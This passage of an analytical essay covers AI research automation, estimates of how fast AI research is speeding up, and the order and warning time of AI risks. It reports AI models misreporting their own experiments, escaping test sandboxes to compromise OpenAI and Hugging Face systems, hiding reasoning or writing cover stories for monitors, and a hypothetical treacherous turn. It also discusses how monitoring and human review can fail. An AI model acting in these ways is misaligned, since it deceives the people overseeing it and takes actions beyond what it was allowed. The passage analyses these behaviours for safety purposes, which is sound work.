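Checking AI's claims takes time too. In Epoch AI's test, both models, Fable 5 and Sol, reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left its own out entirely. Suppose an agent reports 50 improvements, only 5 of them are real, and a researcher needs a day to check each one. She spends ten days checking for every real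 improvement, so the agent has slowed her down if she could have found one herself in eight.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that companies track 14 measures together instead of relying on any one. Several of them track whether people can still catch mistakes and sabotage by AI, which matters even if research doesn't speed up. The table shows five that relate to how much research AI does and how fast the field advances.

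| Measure | Possible sign of automation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Less time coding, more time checking AI's work | New company priorities |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people for the same work | Funding problems or a change of strategy |
| Use of compute | More for AI agents inside the company relative to customers | Changes in customer demand |
| Compute as a share of research spending | A larger share | Bigger training runs or more expensive chips |
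| Compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance | A faster fall | Better data or larger-scale training |

Only the last of these directly measures AI progress. The number of researchers could even rise as AI takes over more tasks, because people who can do the remaining work become more valuable.

Chan and colleagues also warn that research may speed up very unevenly as it is automated. If AI did everything except set the direction of research, most measures would show almost complete automation, but the pace of progress would still depend on a few people. Automating that last job might speed up research enormously while barely changing the measures.

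### Two readings of the same evidence

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on automated AI research, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views mostly formed two camps. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important tasks.

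The workshop found that new data might not settle the argument, because each camp could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. For example, AI was surprisingly bad at using a mouse and keyboard at the time. This suggested to one camp that AI lacked general intelligence, but the other could blame poor software tools and expect AI to catch up as soon as someone improved them.

Anthropic's 80 per cent figure is open to the same dispute. Someone who expects an explosion will see coding as the first large part of research that AI has automated, and will expect better models to automate the rest. A sceptic can answer that code is unusually easy to specify and test, so automating it is little evidence that AI can automate work that is harder to specify or test. On this view, faster coding only means that the company reaches the next obstacle sooner.

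Some participants thought that researchers' work would change. In what Toner and colleagues call the expanding pie model, each round of automation leads researchers to discover new things that only people can do. Progress could then be very fast without making researchers unnecessary. The shift at Anthropic from writing code to reviewing it fits this model, but it also fits one in which reviewing is automated next.

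The workshop participants suggested watching how quickly AI moves up through four levels of research skill: engineering, running experiments, having ideas and setting strategy. When they met, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Epoch AI's SDPO test (InnovationEval) and the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues now cover parts of them. If models go from failing those tests to passing them within a year or so, as they did with many coding tests, the sceptics' claim that coding is a special case will be much harder to defend.

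### Measuring the acceleration itself

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt so far to find out whether AI research has sped up inside a company. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR based this estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

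Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. They estimated that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. One possible reason is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

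Even a real acceleration might have causes other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once compute for experiments is included. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and the company also doubles its compute for experiments, progress becomes twice as fast. The extra labour alone would make it only 1.46 times as fast.

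Anthropic may have bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, so one could reasonably give AI credit for some of the compute when estimating how fast the company would now be without AI. But separating AI's contribution from that of compute matters for predicting what would happen if the chip supply stopped growing, because much of the acceleration might then disappear.

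Anthropic's safety policy defines the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that the company has already crossed it. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so the evidence for a substantial acceleration is stronger than the evidence that it is above or below 2.

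People outside the companies have even less evidence. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) points out that companies may keep new AI algorithms secret, so research could speed up without any change in the published record.

A company could get much better evidence by randomly assigning some of its research teams the newest models and others the models from a year earlier, with the same compute budget. Outside evaluators would then measure how much each team's work improved a model on tasks not used during development. Refusals to take part spoiled METR's repeat trial, but few people would refuse here because the second group would have older models instead of no AI.

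A single experiment of this kind would measure how much a year's improvement in AI speeds up research. The company would have to repeat it with each new generation, keeping the compute budget fixed, to find out whether the effect is growing. If the teams with the newest models wrote eight times as much code but improved the model no faster than the others, the company would know that the extra code had not sped up progress.

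## In what order would the risks arrive, and with how much warning?

If AI speeds up AI research, it also brings forward the dangers of AI. Drexler expected this to affect what he called conventional risks first. These include unpredictable failures, crime, destabilising military uses and economic disruption. He thought they were "apt to arrive more swiftly than expected", and perhaps in more acute forms.

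### From misuse to autonomous agents

Harms that require only one AI ability would arrive before those that require many. A swindler can start imitating customers' voices on the day a good voice service goes on sale. An AGI agent that could overcome human resistance would have to be good at planning, persuasion, hacking and much else. Drexler expects companies to sell each of these abilities as a service before such an agent exists, so banks, armies and software companies should have a chance to use them for defence.

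Some of the early harm involves no crime or malfunction. A program that keeps a bakery's accounts for $20 a month helps the baker and costs a bookkeeper her income. Drexler points out that both sides can have legitimate interests in such cases, so the remedy has to be political. He also expects AI to please some of the people it harms, as addictive games do. These users are unlikely to report a problem, because the product gives them what they want.

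Dangerous agents come late in this order, but they could still come soon. If voice fraud became common next year and a dangerous agent appeared two years later, Drexler would be right about the order, but defenders would have had only two years to prepare. He considers extreme risks relatively avoidable but warns that they too could arise more quickly than people expect. His argument that society could contain a hostile superintelligent agent assumes a well-prepared world, in which people have used the earlier services to strengthen their defences.

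In a breakthrough model, the dangerous agent may arrive before most of the useful services. Its makers would have worked only with much weaker programs, whose failures might teach them little about it. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people must align a dangerously intelligent system on the "first critical try", because a failure would leave no one alive to learn from it. Rocket engineers, by contrast, could learn from the many rockets they lost before they reached orbit reliably. A safety researcher who accepts Drexler's model can plan to learn from failures as they occur, but one who accepts Yudkowsky's needs a theory that works the first time.

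### Small failures before large ones

Drexler hopes for early warning because, in the history of engineering, large failures have rarely come before smaller ones. Small aircraft crashed before large ones did. Programs misread handwritten digits, and later misidentified objects in photographs, before anyone put machine vision in a self-driving car. The developers of an advanced AI will have worked with several generations of similar but simpler systems, so they should know what kinds of surprise to expect, even though they won't be able to predict the next one.

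This is a good argument that the first failure will probably be small, but it doesn't show that experience with small failures prevents large ones. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. They had many smaller explosions to learn from, but none had revealed the mistake.

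A problem may also stay hidden until a system is powerful. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with harmful goals behaves well while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise correct it, and acts on those goals once they can't stop it. Its safety record would therefore look good right up to the disaster.

One reply is that an AI would have to be good at deception from the start to avoid detection. Less capable models would try to deceive people too early and get caught, which is the kind of small failure Drexler expects. But developers might then train the next model on the attempts they had caught, which could either remove the tendency to deceive or teach the model to deceive more skilfully. Developers would detect fewer attempts in both cases, so the drop wouldn't show which had happened.

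Developers try to catch deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this text does not always reflect a model's real motivations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to lie in their chain of thought.

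Even a clear warning is useful only if people have time to act on it. Suppose AI first escapes from test environments when it can handle four-hour tasks, and could do grave damage once it can handle 32-hour tasks. That gap is three doublings in task length, which would take about 19 months at METR's long-run rate of 196 days per doubling, but less than nine months at the more recent rate of 89 days. A law that took 18 months to pass would be just in time at the slower rate, but about nine months late at the faster one.

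In 2019 Drexler saw substantial reason to think that affordable hardware could already run superhuman AI if someone wrote the right software, which would make extremely rapid change possible. He thought developers could still avoid disaster, but only with "informed caution and a security mindset".

Finally, people may notice a failure and carry on. Drexler wrote that unexpected problems in development would be "studied, avoided, or tolerated, but not ignored", but tolerating a problem can be as dangerous as not knowing about it. Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets. Managers came to accept the damage because every shuttle had returned safely. On the cold morning of Challenger's launch, a seal failed and seven astronauts died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the "normalisation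 of deviance".

### The incidents of 2026

Several failures at OpenAI in 2026 partly test Drexler's argument. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company tested its models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards reduced, and the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and, without being told to target it, the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

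This happened in July, and on 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was introducing automated monitoring. According to Fortune, the monitors were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they had to pause the work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its main safety document, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

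These changes were not enough, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors detected the access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

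During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI wants this documentation to become safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments that other dangerous industries use, though it admits that AI is harder to analyse rigorously than aircraft or nuclear power. In October OpenAI said it would stop giving frontier models internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

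Also during the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October to do complex tasks with less human help. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). About seven weeks later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

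Much of this fits Drexler's expectations. The known failures were serious but not catastrophic, and OpenAI responded to each one. The August rules allowed up to an hour between detection and a pause, which is a long time when an agent can work several times as fast as a person. By November the system automatically paused a frontier research model's work if it reached the internet, and could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI has teams of its own models try to escape so that it can find weak points in its barriers.

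But the repairs after July did not prevent another escape in September. California has since sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments. A large number of recorded incidents could mean that a company is good at noticing small failures, or that it has come to tolerate them. A more informative measure would be how often the same kind of failure recurs after the company says it has fixed the cause.

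The incidents fit Drexler's order of risks less well than his claim about small failures. He hoped AI would strengthen the world's software before any agent could mount a serious attack, but Hugging Face's defences were not ready. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage if they act quickly. However, the models that broke into Hugging Face were not AGI agents in Drexler's sense. They were taking a hacking test that people had set, and they exceeded its limits.

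### Stronger models behind closed doors

The public can learn only from failures it hears about, and the strongest models are unreleased. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have models far more powerful than those they have released, and that these models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely.

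Some of Mills's sources said that the most advanced models hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, models have begun to conceal things while people can still catch at least some of them. That would provide the warning missing from Bostrom's scenario, although nobody can count the cases the monitors missed.

The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist than contented ones. Still, the companies' replies did not contradict the central claim. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in August that its unreleased models showed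 "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic said at the time that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a similar pause.

When progress is faster, the same delay between internal use and release leaves a larger gap in capability between a company's internal and public models. If the internal models are six months ahead, they can handle tasks about twice as long when the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 196 days, and about four times as long when it doubles every 89 days. People who use only the public models would then be preparing for less capable models than the company already has.

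Drexler expected competition to prevent this sort of isolation. One of his section titles is "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed", and he thought any advanced system would exist alongside many others of similar ability, which could help to check it. Employees at both companies are now debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. That would keep the models away from criminals, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company itself would still be exposed, and most of the people who could use the models to find and repair weaknesses in their own software would not have access to them.

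Outside inspectors could make up for some of the lost warning. Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety at OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive than that.

### Harm without a single failure

An early-warning system that looks for accidents will miss harm that accumulates while everything seems to work. Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning will make people much better at achieving what they can measure, which would give measurable goals an advantage over the ones people care about. For instance, a city might tell an AI to reduce reported crime. The AI could help the police catch burglars, or it could make reporting a burglary so tedious that victims stop trying. The city's figures would improve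 in both cases.

Christiano's essay also describes a more abrupt ending. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, because doing so is a good way to perform well in training. They would behave usefully while society gradually came to depend on them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack might make many of them fail at once, and society would by then depend on them too much to recover.

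Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that Christiano was describing a familiar problem. Economists have long studied what happens when a client hires an agent, such as a lawyer, who knows more than the client and has different interests. Hanson saw nothing in that research to suggest that the client's losses become enormous as the agent gets cleverer. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the research in 2020 and found that it rarely considers agents much more capable than their employers, so it is weak evidence for either side. A client can also replace a bad lawyer, which would be harder if every available lawyer had the same training and faults.

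*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could lose influence without any AI seeking power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI does the work, they need people less. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few data centres has less reason to keep its citizens educated and employed than one that relies on taxes on wages, much as some oil states can neglect their people. The companies that own the data centres could then use their wealth to influence the law, which would make it harder for citizens to reverse the change.

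One reply is that people would still have votes and property, and could ask their own AI systems to warn them and act for them. This reply is strong if most people have trustworthy AI while they still have political power. In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit objects that such answers often move the hard part of the problem elsewhere. An AI adviser can tell a citizen how to vote, but it can't by itself make a government respect the result when the government no longer depends on her work or taxes.

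Each step in this process could look like ordinary economic news, such as a company automating its payroll department or a ministry starting to draft its rules with AI. The warning signs would be slow changes in statistics, such as the share of national income that goes to wages or the share of tax that comes from workers. Drexler's argument about small failures doesn't help much here, since each step might count as a success for the people who took it.

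### From capability to use

How soon such harms could build up depends on how quickly people put AI to use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and the much slower process of changing how people and organisations work. When factories first got electric motors, many owners replaced the central steam engine but kept the layout that had suited it. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

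Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hospital program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers evaluated it. Hospitals therefore have good reason to adopt such tools cautiously. On this view, as in Drexler's argument, the delay gives people time to find problems while the stakes are still limited.

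Recent figures on business use mostly support them. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it every day. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37 per cent of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

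Economic disruption has been milder than Drexler's order of risks might suggest. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November. Some groups may already be losing out. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. But OpenAI's agents escaped from tests before AI had caused any general rise in unemployment.

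The incidents also show that the argument from slow adoption applies only to harms that require adoption. The models that broke into Hugging Face had no customers yet. A laboratory can give a new model access to powerful computers on the day it finishes training, without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend sensible, familiar precautions for such cases, such as giving a system only the access it needs, but the September escape happened because someone had configured that kind of barrier incorrectly.

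### Broad automation or automated research

People would get more warning if AI transformed ordinary work before it transformed research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that this is the order to expect. US labour productivity grew by 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and the paper estimates that R&D accounted for only about 0.4 percentage points of that. About half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment. The United States also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating ordinary jobs could earn far more money than automating research.

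Research is also harder to automate than it looks. Epoch AI reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do the whole job would need physical skill and the ability to manage long projects, and with those abilities it could probably do most other jobs too. Epoch AI therefore expects several waves of highly visible job losses, and a large change in public opinion, before AI causes explosive growth.

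But AI research may be an exception. AI researchers are so well paid that even an expensive AI can be worth using in their place. A failed experiment wastes computing time, whereas a medical error can kill a patient, and few regulations require a human to do the research. AI companies also understand this job better than any other and have detailed records of how their staff do it. Epoch AI's main reply is that automated AI research would soon run short of compute for experiments, as in the growth models with a low elasticity of substitution.

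Economic value is also a poor measure of strategic importance. Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park made up a tiny part of the national economy, but their work affected the course of the war. A country that automated only chip design and cyberattacks might gain a great deal of power with little effect on its economic output.

So far, AI research is being automated ahead of the wider economy. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before, while most US businesses do not yet use AI. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has placed GPT-6.2 Astra in its "High" category for AI self-improvement, a level its GPT-5.6 models had not reached. But Epoch AI's argument is about complete automation, and AI is still weak at choosing problems and judging results. Epoch AI's order looks more plausible in biology, because people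 still have to do much of the laboratory work.

The two routes would show up in different data. Broad automation would affect wages, vacancies and unemployment, which governments already publish every month. Automated AI research might barely affect any of these, since even a laboratory that replaced its entire research staff would eliminate only a few thousand jobs. The best early evidence of it would come from inside the companies, from the measures Chan and colleagues proposed and the number of weeks each new model takes to develop.

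## Which AI capabilities should be developed first?

People can influence which AI capabilities come first if capabilities arrive one by one, but they have little choice if a breakthrough gives one system most of its abilities at about the same time. Automation increases this influence because a laboratory can move a million AI workers to a new project in an afternoon, whereas retraining a chemist as a security engineer takes years.

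In *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, an essay from his newsletter AI Prospects, Drexler argues that automating research will change how teams choose projects. Research leaders currently have too few skilled people, wait months for results and see many projects fail, so they favour projects that are likely to work. Drexler expects automation to narrow the differences in difficulty between projects, so that the main question becomes what a team should build first rather than what it can build. He advises teams to pursue important goals even when they are hard, because the goals will still be important once they become easier. He would put scientific tools, medicine and ways to verify agreements ahead of anything that weakens biosecurity or makes public debate less reliable.

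This argument holds only if automation speeds up hard projects more than easy ones. Suppose a laboratory can spend 2 months on a better chatbot, worth 1 unit of benefit, or 40 months on a system that detects new diseases, worth 10. The chatbot yields 0.5 units per month and the detector 0.25. If AI makes both projects ten times as fast, the chatbot still yields twice as much per month. But if AI cuts the chatbot to half a month and the detector to one month, the chatbot yields 2 units per month and the detector 10. Drexler has a reason to expect something like the second case, because many hard projects are hard mainly because they combine many components, and AI can test hundreds of combinations at once. Work on a detector that needs years of hospital records would not speed up this way.

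Drexler argues against waiting for a hard problem to become easy, because teams discover that a problem has become solvable only by working on it, so those who started early will solve it first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) favors waiting on some problems. It argues that there is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster, but that treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate however good the AI advisers are. It also considers what would happen if a century of technological progress took place in ten years. If the events of the last century had happened ten times faster, but people had thought no faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

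### Differential technology development

The idea of choosing which technologies to develop first is older than current AI. In a 2002 paper on human extinction, Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential. He suggested slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. For biological weapons, this meant developing vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying the weapons as long as possible. This strategy is now known as differential technological development.

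Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute argues in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that Bostrom's proposal is too dismissive of bans. A ban can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop everyone. Public opposition never stopped nuclear power altogether, but it made some designs so expensive to pursue that companies hardly explored them. Delay can also be easier when one company controls an essential tool. The Dutch firm ASML has a near-monopoly on advanced machines for printing chips, so the United States was able to restrict China's access by pressuring a single supplier.

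More recent proposals apply the idea to AI itself. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, distinguish between speeding up particular applications and promoting safer ways of building AI. For example, a funder might support agents that reason in readable text rather than agents whose reasoning is hidden. If other developers then build on the readable design, the benefit could last for many years. But rich companies usually decide which designs succeed, and supporting a new design may speed up AI in general more than supporting one application.

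Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends developing applications that forecast new dangers, help rivals negotiate, verify treaties, detect new diseases and automate AI safety research. Companies will build some of these anyway, but markets tend to neglect work whose benefits the developer can't sell. In *Preparing for Launch*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives the examples of AI that repeats scientific studies to check them and AI that investigates medicines nobody can patent.

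A government that wanted better forecasting tools could collect past forecasts and their outcomes for developers to train and test their systems on. It could also reserve computing power for the work and ensure its officials were allowed to use the resulting tools. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use models already available to the public. Forethought thinks such efforts might bring forward a popular application by only weeks or months, but a neglected one by many months or even years. It considers even a small gain valuable if it means a protective tool arrives before the danger it protects against.

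A later Forethought note, *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, also proposes holding some capabilities back. An international project would have a monopoly on very large training runs aimed at automating AI research, designing chips or producing technologies such as engineered diseases. Companies could still train other powerful models, and governments would use grants, prizes and advance orders to encourage "artificial wisdom", meaning AI that is good at forecasting, policy advice and ethical reasoning.

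The note therefore disagrees with Drexler about the most important capability in the order, automated AI research. He expects it to make protective tools easier to build, while the note treats it as the most worrying capability because it could make every other danger arrive faster than people can respond. The note's order would give people more time, but it would be difficult to enforce. Programming is among the most valuable things AI does for ordinary customers, and a model that programs well is already useful for AI research. The note itself warns that someone might adapt a permitted model to a prohibited use.

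### What a few months can change

Suppose a country's hospitals, banks and power stations rely on software with 1,000 serious undiscovered flaws. A new AI can find all of them in a day. Defenders get it first, and attackers get an equally good one some months later. Programmers can repair 150 flaws a month, and users take another month to install each repair. The table shows the situation when attackers get their AI. The last column covers an attack that needs five particular flaws, and assumes programmers repair flaws in random order.

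| Defenders' lead | Flaws still open | Chance that all five flaws are still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,000 | 100% |
| 3 months | 700 | 17% |
| 6 months | 250 | 0.1% |

Increasing the lead from three months to six removes about two-thirds of the remaining flaws, but makes this attack about 170 times less likely to work. Attackers could look for a different combination, so the real benefit would be smaller. Faster repairs help as much as a longer lead. At 300 repairs a month, a three-month lead would leave 400 flaws open and a six-month lead would leave none. A faster AI would barely help, since the defenders already have the full list on the first day.

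Something similar happened in April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* explained that the model might find five vulnerabilities in one program and combine them into a new attack. The security executive Alex Stamos told Platformer that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up.

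Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that participants found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month. Repairs were much slower, especially for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers, who had repaired 75. A repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies that could repair their own code were faster, using another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

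The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on his blog Schneier on Security, that Anthropic withheld the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking its figures. If Schneier is right about the other models, the defenders' lead was much shorter than six months, because attackers could already have used those models.

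In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. Meanwhile, SC Media UK reported that cheaper open-weight models were starting to catch up. One tester found that results depended less on the model than on the software that directed it toward likely weak points. Attackers may therefore be able to end the defenders' lead without a model as good as Mythos.

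### Human direction of fast research

Somebody has to choose the order in which capabilities are developed and check that automated researchers follow it. Drexler thinks people can do this without slowing basic research. People who participate in the research, for example by approving each experiment, may delay all the later steps. But people can also guide research by setting its aims and assessing its results, or monitor it by watching how it uses resources and what its new components can do. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the main research loop, so research can continue while people do them.

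Drexler's argument depends on basic research having no direct effect on the world until someone turns it into an application. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments before anyone had turned them into applications. The company had to stop training for eleven days when its monitors detected the September escape. Monitoring therefore causes delay whenever something seems to be wrong, and a company in a close race will be tempted to dismiss an ambiguous alarm.

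Human attention is also limited. Suppose automated researchers make 1,000 changes a week to the AI that will do the next week's research, and ten people can examine ten changes each. If only one change is dangerous and they choose at random, they have a 10 per cent chance of catching it before the AI starts using it. They could hold every change until someone had examined it, but a week's changes would take them ten weeks, and they would be back in the loop. An AI reviewer could pick out the 100 most suspicious changes for them to examine. If its selection included the dangerous change nine times out of ten, they would have a good chance of catching it, but they would be relying on an AI to decide which changes they examined.

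Guidance is also difficult because people need to recognise good results. In Epoch AI's test of research ability, models reran their experiments until chance produced a better score. A research director who read only the models' reports might have given more computing power to methods that didn't work. Drexler suggests judging new components by how well they perform in applications. This is easy for a component that makes translation faster, but much harder for one meant to stop an AI from deceiving people, because successful deception would also look like a good result.

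### Who keeps the strategic decisions

Drexler expects leaders to keep making strategic decisions themselves, with AI only offering suggestions. Even in an emergency, they could scan a short list of options and choose by instinct. But they could still lose real control if their AI advisers learned to manipulate them. Suppose an AI can recommend a factory plan that would earn a company $10 million but has only a 50 per cent chance of approval, or a more flattering plan that would earn $6 million and has a 90 per cent chance. If developers reward the AI for the money its advice earns, it does better by recommending the flattering plan, which has an expected value of $5.4 million against $5 million. Drexler proposes judging advice by what it would achieve if the client accepted it. The first plan would then score $10 million and the second $6 million, and the AI would gain nothing by making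 either sound more attractive.

Developers also have to sell their systems, which could undermine this solution. Drexler admits that competition may favour advice that people like over advice that is good for them, and he expects people to use AI for deception on a large scale. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* recommends having several AI systems propose competing plans and others criticise the plans, with people making the final choice. That would make it harder for one system to hide a bad plan. But it wouldn't help a leader who is too busy to read the criticism and always chooses the first option, because the AI that orders the list would then be making the decision.

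### The prepared-world argument

Drexler thinks that developing AI capabilities in the right order could make even a hostile superintelligent agent containable. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described "superpowers" in areas such as hacking and strategic planning. An agent has a superpower only if its ability in that area far exceeds that of the rest of the world combined. Drexler points out that an agent with extraordinary hacking skills would not have this superpower if defenders had similar skills and far more computers. He therefore wants people to use advanced AI services to build defences before any such agent appears.

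First, some AI systems would design attacks while others designed defences against them, in simulations that favoured the attackers. People would then install defences with a large margin of safety. They would also need ongoing surveillance to detect anyone acquiring dangerous physical capabilities, and security forces able to stop them. The plan does not require hostile agents to share human values. Drexler prefers this plan to putting one friendly AGI agent in charge of the world, because people would not agree on the agent's values and powerful countries would try to prevent the takeover.

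The argument assumes that broad, capable services come before dangerous agents, and that defenders control most of the resources and have enough time to install what they design. It also assumes that the defensive systems remain trustworthy and that powerful governments accept the surveillance. Drexler acknowledges that he describes a possible outcome without explaining how to reach it, and that his sketch raises more questions than it answers.

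Superior resources may also be insufficient where one successful attack is enough. If a defence stops 99.9 per cent of attempts to release an engineered disease, and attackers make 1,000 independent attempts, there is only a 37 per cent chance that all of them fail. Software is a more favourable case, because Drexler can point to operating systems with mathematical proofs of security. Such a proof can rule out whole classes of attack, although it won't stop an employee from giving away a password.

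### Objections to choosing an order

Many technologies are useful for both attack and defence. Nielsen gives the example of Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which would have protected Americans but might also have made the United States less afraid of retaliation and so more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine can support an attack if a country protects its own people before releasing the disease. Judgements about which technologies are protective also change. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now call superintelligence protective.

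Nielsen thinks the idea has some use, since some technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials, are clearly protective. But he doubts that people can predict the long-term effects of many new technologies, and recommends repeated assessments by independent groups. His criticism is a particular problem for the prepared world, because he expects surveillance to increase risk by default. It matters less for projects like Glasswing, in which defenders and attackers want the same tool, because a developer can choose who gets access first without deciding whether the technology itself is good or bad.

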